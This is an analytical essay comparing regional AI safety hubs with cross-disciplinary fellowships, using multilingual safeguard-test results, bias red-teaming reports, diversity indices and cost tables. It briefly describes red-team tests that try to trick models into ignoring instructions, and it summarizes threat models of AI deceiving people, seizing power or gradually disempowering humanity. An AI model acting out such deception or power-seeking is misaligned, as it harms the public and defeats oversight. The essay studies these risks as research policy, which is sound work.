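The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* says that anyone who claims a social position brings an advantage should specify which subjects the advantage covers and why it exists. A mechanic knows better than a car's owner what is wrong with the car, because repairing cars is the mechanic's job. People in Nairobi are similarly well placed to notice how Kenyans use chatbots and what goes wrong when they do. It is much harder to see why living there would help someone work out how a neural network stores a fact. The argument from social position therefore supports hubs mainly for research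 on governance and on AI systems in use, and gives little reason to expect different results in interpretability.

Harding argues that starting from marginalised lives is necessary for the greatest objectivity but doesn't guarantee it, and that researchers can start there wherever they live. A researcher from San Francisco could spend a month in Kenyan clinics and come back with the nurse's question. A hub's practical advantage is that its staff could return to the clinic the following week.

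### What a hub can supply

A hub might supply several things that are hard to find in California or London. Two cheaper arrangements could provide some of them: established organisations could hire people abroad to work remotely, or they could rely on migrants who already live near their offices. The entries in this table are judgements, and the evidence for them varies in strength:

| What a hub might supply | Could remote jobs supply it? | Could migrants supply it? |
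|---|---|---|
| People who cannot or will not move | Yes, if they can work without much supervision | No |
| Knowledge of local languages | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of how people there use AI | Mostly | Partly, though it goes out of date |
| Access to local governments and their data | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Distance from the dominant social circle | Partly | Hardly at all |

Demand for places seems high. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports that more than 1,000 people applied for a programme in Cape Town in early 2026. The programme accepted ten, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Applicants came from around the world, including some from Oxford and Stanford, so the number doesn't show how many Africans were unable to move. Remote jobs would help the most experienced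 of the rejected applicants, but beginners need someone to notice when they are stuck, which is easier in a shared office.

Regional hubs can also be hard for foreign researchers to join. In 2025 the Singapore AI Safety Hub advertised for a senior leader to work on site, but it did not offer visa sponsorship. A researcher in Jakarta who could not get a visa for California might have been unable to take the Singapore job either.

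Access to governments is probably the hardest benefit to replace. A remote employee of a Californian non-profit can meet Kenyan officials, but the officials may be more willing to share records with a Kenyan university or public agency. A Kenyan who has moved to London is further away, and their contacts at home will change jobs.

Distance from the field's dominant circle is the benefit regional hubs can most easily lose. A hub that teaches newcomers the same introductory course as everyone else passes on that course's questions and assumptions, so newcomers can adopt the dominant circle's way of thinking before they leave home.

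### Testing AI systems in ten languages

The value of language knowledge is the easiest to measure. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of whether the safeguards of two AI models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked as well in nine other languages as in English. AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain ran the test.

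The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, covering only part of the set in some languages. Singapore's institute put the prompts to the two models and used a third model to rate each reply as acceptable or not. People who knew the language then checked the ratings.

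On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. For privacy, safeguards were weaker in English.

Human checkers disagreed with the automated judge on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. In the worst case, the disagreements were frequent enough to hide a gap as large as any the institutes found between English and another language.

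The institutes ran most tests only once and had few reviewers for most languages. The two models date from 2024, so newer ones may have smaller gaps. But a team that relies on an automated judge would still need someone who reads Japanese to check whether the judge is reliable in Japanese.

Someone who provides knowledge of Japanese doesn't have to live in Japan. No institute from China, India or Iran took part, so people in other countries did the work in Cantonese, Telugu and Farsi. At Canada's institute, which was responsible for Cantonese, a native speaker corrected machine translations that repeatedly switched to Mandarin. This is strong evidence that migrants can provide knowledge of a language.

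The Canadian work also shows the limits of such knowledge. The team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by Canadian law and from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer worked as tests because what they asked about was not a misuse of AI in that setting. A team in Hong Kong could have judged the replies by the rules that most of those readers live under.

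Local speakers had less influence on the questions. Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and 251 from a set developed by Meta. Only the remaining 48, or 7%, came from a collection developed by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The institutes were therefore mostly checking how well existing questions worked in new languages. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

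### When local experts choose the questions

An earlier exercise in Singapore gave local experts more control. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, describes working with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence and institutions in nine Asian countries. Before testing began, specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own country.

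The experts' choices only partly overlapped with familiar Western ones such as gender and religion. The Indian group chose caste, and experts in five of the nine countries chose prejudice about which part of the country a person comes from. A researcher in California could have read about either, but would first have had to suspect that an AI model might get it wrong.

Fifty-four of these experts came to Singapore in November 2024 and tried to get biased replies from four AI models. They wrote as ordinary users, without trying to trick the models, and worked in both English and a regional language. Trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies the experts had flagged as biased, and 86% of the accepted cases took only one message. Questions that sounded complimentary, such as which South Korean province has the most attractive people, worked especially well.

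Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases. This suggests that safeguards were weaker outside English, but the experts may also have been better at finding bias in the languages they knew best. IMDA treats the results as indicative only.

A month later, 308 people in seven countries took part online. Reviewers accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions, or 61%, compared with 60% for the experts in Singapore. The online participants found only about 6 cases each, compared with the experts' 25, but they worked whenever they liked and may have spent much less time. Remote participants therefore seem able to supply reliable local knowledge without an office, as long as somebody organises them and pays for the reviewing. The reviewing can be expensive. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that it took a great deal of time and labour, and that every reviewer had to know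 both English and the regional language.

The exercise measured stereotypes, which many alignment researchers would class as AI ethics rather than safety. One reason to ask different people is that they may define safety differently. But a test of stereotypes provides little evidence about whether experts in Hanoi or Chennai would notice new dangers from much more capable systems.

### Singapore

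Singapore has more AI safety institutions than any other new centre described here, and they differ in how much they depend on the older centres. The government's AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and the Centre has a $50 million research grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the institute's initial interests as testing, safe model design, checking the origin and reliability of content, and governance, all of which would be familiar to a researcher in London.

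Its more unusual contribution is to bring neighbouring countries together. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak private data. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the participants found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. The institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test AI agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled sensitive data along the way, which a test of only the final result would have missed.

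Bringing experts together can also make their priorities more alike. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on shared research priorities at a conference Singapore hosted in 2025. Such an agreement may help governments that have no priorities of their own. But if funders in all 11 countries followed the same list, they would all neglect whatever it left out.

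Universities add work that depends more on local experience. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) built safety tests for the languages Singaporeans use, including Singlish, the local variety of English. Translating a test into the world's major languages would not reveal gaps in Singlish, because those languages include English but not Singlish.

The Singapore AI Safety Hub is separate from the government institute and provides shared offices, events and a community. Its founder came from abroad. According to the hub's announcement, speakers at its launch party included people from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society, none of which began in Singapore. One was there to discuss mechanistic interpretability. The hub usefully lets such people stay in Singapore and keep one another company, but their research questions probably come largely from their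 employers.

FAR.AI, a non-profit based in Berkeley, has opened an office in Singapore. FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) dates the news to August 2026 and describes the office as the organisation's first outside the United States. In its press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, FAR.AI says the office will anchor its long-term presence in Asia. A headcount by city would show more geographic variety, even though the employer is the same.

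### Cape Town

Cape Town has two quite different efforts. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance. The British Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund it, according to the University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*.

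These funders are governments rather than the field's usual philanthropic donors, and the change of funder could matter as much as the change of continent. Governments also have their own preferences. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* says that the hub will represent African priorities in global debates and help to strengthen democracy, which is a broader aim than preventing loss of control over advanced AI.

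The hub is too new to have much of a record. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. These figures look like targets. One planned method, research in communities with the people AI affects, would depart from the benchmarks and experiments that dominate technical safety work, and is close to what Harding recommends.

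Another organisation, AI Safety South Africa, ran the fellowship that attracted more than 1,000 applicants. Its ten fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere. The main topics followed the research objectives of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supported the programme: safety among many interacting AI systems, AI that helps people cooperate, and ways to stop humanity from gradually losing influence. None of these topics is specific to Africa. Manifund said that funders could support fellows who wanted to study something else.

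This fellowship and the university's hub would count equally as evidence that AI safety has spread to Cape Town. The fellowship mainly gives more people a chance to work on existing questions. The hub is more likely to produce new questions because it has different funders and plans to use a different method, but it has not yet shown that it can.

### Nairobi

The ILINA Program, which began in Kenya, trains African researchers to work on the largest risks from AI. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard. According to a profile by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge and a LawAI affiliate. These connections help ILINA's fellows find mentors and jobs, but they also tie the programme to the established AI safety community.

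ILINA listed six research areas for its 2025 fellowship in AI governance. At least two were specific to poorer countries: how to get their governments to take existential risks seriously, and what those governments could do to influence the development of AI. Others, such as how to prevent AI from helping someone carry out a large biological attack, could have been proposed by researchers in London. A later list of seven areas included advice for African policymakers based on new data about how AI affects their countries, which would be hard for researchers in London to collect.

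One of the programme's questions concerns traditional African thought on the long-term future. CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, a profile on the website of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says that Abungu's recent work included this topic. Much AI safety research rests on ideas about what people owe to future generations, and those ideas come mostly from English-speaking philosophers. Studying ideas about ancestors and descendants in other traditions might show that a premise assumed to be universal is particular to those philosophers' tradition.

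LawAI's profile, which seems to be the more recent of the two, doesn't mention that subject. It lists liability for highly capable AI instead, which researchers in the established centres also study. This is consistent with assimilation, but a few lines of biography are weak evidence, and people change topics for many reasons.

ILINA has contributed to research on Africa's role in AI safety. Joanna Wiaterek, Abungu and Chinasa Okolo wrote a paper for the Brookings Institution in May 2025 on building African capacity for AI safety and security. Wiaterek's list of publications also includes *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, from August 2025, by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and others. Both papers are about what institutions Africa should have, which is a new subject for the field, but neither title suggests that the paper identifies a hazard other researchers had missed.

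Nobody appears to have counted what share of the hubs' research differs from work in California or London. The programmes described so far allow a rough comparison of how many questions came from the region:

| Programme | Questions or topics | How many were local |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA governance fellowship, 2025 | 6 research areas | At least 2 specific to poorer countries |
| Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town, 2026 | 3 main topics | None |
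| Joint test in ten languages | 699 prompts | 48 from a Japanese collection |
| Singapore's regional test, 2024 | 27 concerns about bias, 3 for each country | All chosen by local experts |

The difference seems to depend on who sets the agenda. All four programmes involved people outside the usual centres, but only the last programme's organisers asked them to define the problem before work began.

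### Hubs that have struggled

Successful hubs are easier to find than failed ones because a group that stops meeting rarely publishes a report about it, but some struggling efforts have left a record. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer-run group, taught introductory courses to 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 of them finished. Kyalo writes in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that the courses produced several promising projects but that the group lacked the capacity to support them. The group asked for $5,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, and had raised nothing with 29 days left in the campaign.

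ILINA has had trouble raising money too. According to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it wanted to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar programmes elsewhere, and was still $79,950 short of its goal. One such stipend was more than twice the total that AI Safety East Africa asked for. Donors may have had good reasons to hold back, but a lack of interested people was evidently not the only obstacle.

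A Japanese government institute took part in the test of ten languages, and Japanese researchers built the test's only local collection of prompts. But Japan's community of AI safety enthusiasts has not become a lasting hub. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, and the community in its capital, Jakarta, consists of a WhatsApp group. Counting East Africa, interest has not yet led to a stable organisation in at least three places. Japan's local contribution came from a national research institute, so a country can add something new to safety research without the kind of hub the field's organisers have in mind.

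### Sending founders abroad

One proposal is to create hubs faster by sending experienced founders to cities without one. Each founder would stay for three to six months, find someone local to own and run the organisation, and help with the website, venue, courses and events. The local leader would receive a salary, and the founder would keep advising them every week or two after leaving. The person who proposed this founded a hub in Lisbon after arriving from abroad, and thinks the plan could produce three or four new hubs a year. The suggested cities include Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta.

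More hubs are needed. A map of AI safety communities used by the field's organisers shows seven in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands. But one critic doubts that a visitor is the right person to start one, because a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and experienced organisers can give advice from a distance. Requiring a local owner partly addresses this objection, but the visiting founder would still bring the instructions and much of the teaching material.

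The plan's criteria for success pose a difficulty for epistemic variety. After a year, there should be at least four new hubs that can run independently, each with regular events and at least ten graduates from its courses. At least five people from each city should have gone on to further fellowships or jobs in AI safety. The plan also lists the risk that a hub's values might drift once it loses touch with the core of the field.

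Some drift would be bad, for instance if a hub stopped caring whether its work made AI safer. But a hub that never moved away from the core's assumptions could not correct them. By the plan's measures, a group in Jakarta would fall short if it discovered a serious new hazard but sent nobody to a fellowship in London.

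## Comparing the two routes on one scale

Adding an economist to a team in Berkeley and starting a new group in Jakarta could both make AI safety research more varied. A funder who can afford only one has to compare how much the resulting work would differ from existing research, how much of that difference would last, and what each option would cost.

### Measuring variety

Researchers who study science often measure variety with the Rao-Stirling index. According to *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013), Rao proposed it in 1982 for mathematical biology, and in 2007 Stirling suggested using it for science and technology in general:

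Δ = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two categories, such as research agendas, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as possible. The sum covers every ordered pair, so each pair of different categories counts twice. The result is the average distance between two pieces of work picked at random. If every distance between different categories were 1, this average would equal 1 minus the sum of squared shares used earlier.

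Older measures combine variety in the narrow sense (the number of categories) with balance (how evenly the work is spread across them). *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) explains that these measures ignore how much the categories differ. Under them, physics and chemistry count as no more alike than physics and law.

Suppose that a field spends 50% of its money on interpretability, 30% on testing models and 20% on governance. Let the distance be 0.3 between interpretability and testing, 0.8 between interpretability and governance, and 0.6 between testing and governance. The index is then:

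2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.322

If a new agenda receives 10% of the money and the others shrink in proportion, the new index is 0.81 × 0.322 + 0.18 × D, where D is the new agenda's average distance from the existing work, weighted by current shares.

| New agenda | Distance from interpretability | Distance from testing | Distance from governance | D | New index |
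|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists design incentives for AI systems | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.394 |
| A hub runs the standard tests in Hausa | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.309 |
| A hub does fieldwork among people who use AI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.392 |

The economists and the fieldwork hub raise the index by almost the same amount. The hub that runs standard tests lowers the index because, with these distances, it only enlarges an agenda that is already close to the biggest one. A new agenda raises the index only if D is above about 0.34.

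### How the choice of distance can decide the answer

The distances in that example are invented, but researchers usually calculate such distances from citations. One method compares the fields that two groups cite by taking 1 minus the cosine similarity of their reference lists. The result is 0 if both groups cite the same fields in the same proportions and 1 if they have no field in common. Suppose the existing testers take 90% of their references from machine learning and 10% from sociology, while the Hausa team takes 80% and 20%. The distance between them is 0.01. Economists who take 25% of their references from machine learning and 75% from economics are at a distance of 0.69 from the testers.

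*Journal Maps* instead places journals on a two-dimensional map and divides the distance between two of them by the map's diagonal. Flattening many dimensions into two can put journals closer together or further apart than they are in the citation data.

Neither method would capture the fact that the Hausa team tests models with people everyone else has ignored. A funder who cared mainly about that could set the distance between two agendas to 1 if they study speakers of different languages and to 0 otherwise. If all existing work concerns English speakers, the index starts at 0. Adding the economists leaves it at 0, while adding the Hausa hub raises it to 0.18.

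The funder could also take a weighted average of the two kinds of distance. The economists then rank higher if language has less than about a third of the weight, and the Hausa hub ranks higher if it has more. To choose the weight, the funder has to decide which mistakes would be worse, and can't do that from citation data.

Another weakness of the index, according to *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018), is that it multiplies only two factors, so it cannot separate number, balance and difference. For example, two equally funded agendas at a distance of 0.64 would score 0.32, almost the same as the three-agenda portfolio above. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) agrees that diversity has those three components, and considers relative variety and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, alongside the index. A funder would benefit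 from looking at all three components before comparing totals.

The index also takes no account of quality. Astrology is a long way from every existing agenda and would score very well.

### The Prague case

Real examples are harder to interpret because the effects of a researcher's discipline, employer and location are difficult to separate. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague is a good test case. Two of its members co-wrote an influential paper in 2025.

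Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve either deliberate misuse or a system that deceives people and then seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one that requires neither and could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did most of the work and governments relied on taxes from AI companies, officials would have less reason to listen to citizens. Giving everyone an income from those taxes would prevent poverty but also make people more dependent on a government they had less power to influence.

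The next table combines the affiliations listed on the paper with each author's known background, drawn partly from the MATS pages *Jan Kulveit* and *Raymond Douglas* and the Foresight Institute page *Nora Ammann*.

| Author | Background | Employer or affiliation in 2025 | Location of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Physics and complex networks | Charles University | Prague |
| Raymond Douglas | Epidemiology research during the pandemic | Telic Research | Unclear |
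| Nora Ammann | Complex systems, philosophy of science, political philosophy | ARIA, a British government research agency; Charles University | Britain and Prague |
| Deger Turan | Unclear | AI Objectives Institute; Metaculus, a forecasting platform | United States |
| David Krueger | Machine learning | Mila, University of Montreal | Montreal |
| David Duvenaud | Machine learning | University of Toronto | Toronto |

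Location explains little of the paper's departure from the standard accounts. Only two of its six authors list an affiliation in Prague, and related ideas had already appeared in the Bay Area. Kulveit and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, who wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019 while at OpenAI in San Francisco. They also credit Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who in 2023 described automated companies that trade mainly with one another until they have no reason to protect human well-being.

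The authors' employers are a slightly better explanation. None of the affiliations is an AI company, and a company might hesitate to publish an argument that competition among companies could leave humanity powerless. But Christiano worked for an AI company, and the affiliations show only where the authors worked at the time. A common funder did not prevent the departure either. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, had paid for the first PIBBSS fellowship, which Ammann co-founded. It had also supported Krueger's earlier research group at Cambridge, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*.

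The argument's content fits the group's discipline best. In May 2024, eight months before the paper appeared, Kulveit described the group's approach in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). Much alignment research simplifies the problem to one person and one AI system. ACS instead expects many people, companies and AI systems to share power, and it borrows from network science and statistical mechanics, where the pattern of interactions can matter more than the details of each part.

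Kulveit already predicted in that interview that corporations might gradually shift their thinking from people to AI, leaving individuals with less bargaining power. Kulveit compared this with countries that depend on oil or diamonds, whose rulers need their citizens less. Filan pointed out that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and still democratic. Kulveit replied that countries that had good institutions before the wealth arrived might develop differently.

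The comparison with oil states comes from political science, but Kulveit is a physicist. The important factors seem to have been a habit of studying whole systems and a willingness to borrow from anyone who had done so, which are closer to method than to the subject of a degree. The paper's precursors also fit this pattern, since the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had asked in 2018 whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people.

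But we can't tell from this case how large the effect of method was. Kulveit earned a doctorate at Charles University, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then returned to Charles University to work. The effects of training and workplace are therefore hard to separate, and the idea may have taken shape at Oxford, an established centre. People also discuss this paper because it was unusual, so a fair comparison would include complex-systems researchers, in Prague and elsewhere, who came up with nothing new.

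Prague may have helped in a different way, by giving people time to develop an idea that others had failed to spread. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says its writer had been trying to make a version of the argument for a while, "with little success", and was glad that someone had finally made it formally. Kulveit told Filan that ACS tries to give researchers an institutional home, whereas people on a fellowship usually move somewhere else when it ends. A university group in Berkeley could also provide such a home, though its rent would be higher.

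Even an unusual paper can share assumptions with the work it departs from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups this one with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's separate account of gradual risk, and criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Working in a different discipline or city does not seem to have been enough to make these authors question that assumption.

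Supporters of either remedy could claim the paper as a success, because Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, which recruits people from other disciplines, and also worked part-time as a research manager at ACS, which is outside the established centres.

### What each route costs

In 2022 PIBBSS paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month for about three months, or roughly $180,000 in total. PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of them made interesting progress, so it spent roughly $18,000 to $30,000 in stipends for each fellow who did. This excludes the cost of staff, travel, retreats and the Prague office.

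*December 2021*, a list of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives a fuller figure of $305,000 for the fellowship. This raises the cost to between $30,500 and $50,800 for each fellow who made interesting progress. PIBBSS also believed it had significantly affected 12 fellows who might otherwise have had little contact with the field, or $25,400 per fellow. The fund had worried that recruits from other disciplines might not stay in AI safety, and PIBBSS said afterwards that it was too early to tell.

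The closest match at a new hub is the 2026 fellowship in Cape Town, which also lasted three months and copied PIBBSS's format. Manifund put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this, about $9,400, which is almost the same as PIBBSS paid. Accommodation took another 10%, research managers 9% and office space 2%. If 30 to 50% of the fellows made interesting progress, as at PIBBSS, each success would have cost $41,000 to $68,000. Because this success rate is borrowed from PIBBSS, the comparison is better evidence about prices than about results.

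The Cape Town funding also brought in less local knowledge than you would expect from the location. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the ten fellows came from eight countries, and only two of those, South Africa and Sudan, are in Africa.

Other hubs mainly provide desks. Trajectory Labs opened in Toronto in January 2025 and offers about 30 people an office, events and mentoring. Open Philanthropy gave it about $250,000, or $8,300 per person. An earlier Toronto office cost about $135,000 for a one-year lease and had room for roughly 15 people, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada — Toronto Coworking Space*. Mox, a hub in San Francisco, budgeted $200,000 for setup and $120,000 a month for running costs, and aimed to support about 150 members.

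| Programme | Total | Cost per person | What the figure omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022, stipends | $180,000 | $9,000 for three months | Staff, travel, retreats, office |
| PIBBSS, 2022, main grant | $305,000 | $15,250 for three months | Any other funding, unpaid help from mentors |
| Cape Town, 2026 | $205,000 for ten fellows | $20,500 for three months | General costs of the host organisation, unpaid help from mentors |
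| Toronto, 2023 office | $135,378 | $9,000 for a year | Researchers' pay |
| Toronto, Trajectory Labs | $250,087 | $8,300, for a year if the grant covers one | Researchers' pay, any other funding |
| San Francisco, Mox | $1.64 million | $10,900 for the first year | Researchers' pay, furnishings left by earlier tenants |

Desks look cheap because someone else pays the people who use them. If each user of the 2023 Toronto office had received PIBBSS's stipend, the monthly cost would have been about $3,750 per person. The PIBBSS fellowship cost about $5,100 and the Cape Town fellowship about $6,800, but both also provided mentors, travel and help with research. Desks in Toronto cost only slightly less than desks in San Francisco, so the saving from a cheaper city may be small.

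Funders who pay for desks also have little say over the research done there. Most of the full-time safety researchers at Trajectory Labs are independent or work remotely for non-profits. The members it named included staff of Epoch AI and FAR.AI, whose research agendas came from elsewhere.

All these figures may soon be out of date. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants totalling almost $1.7 million. That would be about $84,000 for each of 20 fellows, although the money may have covered more than one cohort.

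### One funding decision

Distance, assimilation and cost can go into a single formula. When a group of newcomers is small compared with the field, its effect on the Rao-Stirling index is proportional to D − Δ, the amount by which its distance from existing work exceeds the average distance within that work. Newcomers who assimilate, and join the existing agendas in proportion to their size, leave the index as it was. So:

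variety per dollar = k × (D − Δ) / c

Here k is the share of newcomers who keep their own approach, and c is the cost of one researcher for a year.

Suppose a funder has $2.52 million and pays every researcher $60,000 a year. One option is to recruit economists through a fellowship that costs $15,000 a place. If half of them later leave the field, each one who stays has cost $30,000 to recruit, or $90,000 including a year's pay. Another option is an ordinary regional hub, where each researcher costs an extra $10,000 a year for a desk. Half of the hub's staff plan to do fieldwork, and the other half plan to run the standard tests.

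The third option is a hub, in any location, built around a method the field lacks. Suppose everyone there does fieldwork, with interpreters and an experienced leader, at a cost of $120,000 per researcher. Its staff should be less likely to assimilate, because their closest colleagues use the same method and their jobs don't end after three months. ACS is an existing hub of this kind, though it studies interactions among AI systems instead of doing fieldwork. Some of its experiments are cheap because they need only ordinary paid access to existing models.

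| | Economists | Regional hub | Method hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from existing work (D) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| D − Δ | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Share who keep their approach (k) | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per researcher | $90,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Researchers for $2.52 million | 28 | 36 | 21 |
| Score: researchers × k × (D − Δ) | 5.9 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The method hub comes out ahead although it employs the fewest people. Its lead depends on guesses about assimilation, which nobody has measured. The economists would match it if 59% of them kept their approach instead of half, if the share at the method hub fell to 68%, or if the hub's cost rose to about $141,000 per researcher.

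The regional hub would need to improve much more. It would score higher than the economists only if at least 91% of its staff kept their approach, and it would still score below the method hub if all of them did. Changing what the staff plan to do would help more. If about 82% of them planned fieldwork, the hub would match the economists. At about 95% it would match the method hub, but it would then practically be a method hub itself. A hub that planned only standard tests would have a negative score, however cheap its offices were.

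The regional hub could still rank first if distance were defined differently. Suppose, as in the Hausa example, that only its staff study people whom the field has ignored. It then overtakes the economists once language has 13% of the weight, and the method hub at 17%. A fieldwork hub in Kano or Nairobi would add distance in both method and language. If it matched the method hub in cost and in the share of staff who kept their approach, it would be the best choice in this example until language had about 75% of the weight. Beyond that, the ordinary regional hub would rank first because the same money pays for more people there.

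The score does not measure whether the research is correct. A funder who thought that only a quarter of one option's work would be sound could multiply that option's score by 0.25, which is equivalent to dividing k by four. Even the winning option, the method hub, would change the whole field very little, raising the index from 0.322 to about 0.335 in a field of 1,000 researchers.

### A study that could separate discipline from place

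PIBBSS has come close to running the right experiment by holding a fellowship in London in the summer of 2026, a few months before the one planned for Cape Town. But applicants knew which city they were applying to, so if the Cape Town fellows produce more unusual research, that may be because unusual people wanted to go there.

A better study would assign the city at random:

1. The organisers recruit economists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers who would accept either city. They record where each person grew up, how senior they are and which methods they normally use.
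2. Before anyone travels, each fellow privately writes a research plan, lists the hazards they would look for in a particular AI system, and makes forecasts about AI that will come due within two years.
3. Within each discipline, the organisers draw lots to decide who goes where. Pay, course and funder are the same in both cities, and each mentor works with fellows in both.
4. The fellows repeat the exercise after three months and again after a year. Raters who don't know anyone's discipline or city score the results.

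Engineers could plant some of the flaws in the AI system, so that the organisers would know some of what there was to find. The first set of answers would show what each fellow brought, and later sets would show how much of it remained. Once the forecast outcomes were known, the organisers could check whether people who shared a discipline made more similar errors than people who shared an office. That would provide estimates of the variance components to replace the invented numbers in the earlier examples.

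Randomly assigning fellows to cities would settle only the effect of the city. The organisers couldn't randomly assign disciplines, so differences between disciplines might still reflect the kind of person each one attracts. They could partly address this by randomly choosing half the fellows in each discipline for a short course in, say, adversarial testing, which would show how much method matters by itself. They also couldn't assign place of origin, but with Kenyans and Americans in both cities, they could separate its effect from that of place of work.

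The main obstacle is sample size. Two cohorts of 20 would have a good chance of detecting a difference between cities only if it were at least 0.9 standard deviations. In the expert surveys compared earlier, only the gap between safety researchers and other academics was that large. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 126 fellows if they worked independently, but people in one office influence one another. If just 5% of the variation in results came from the cohort, the study would need about 245 fellows and cost $5 million at the Cape Town price. Testing whether economists respond to a move differently from engineers would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

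A fellowship could begin with the easiest part, asking every new fellow for a private list of hazards before the first day of the course. If several programmes used the same questions and pooled the answers, they could start measuring assimilation within a year or two, without sending anyone to a different city.
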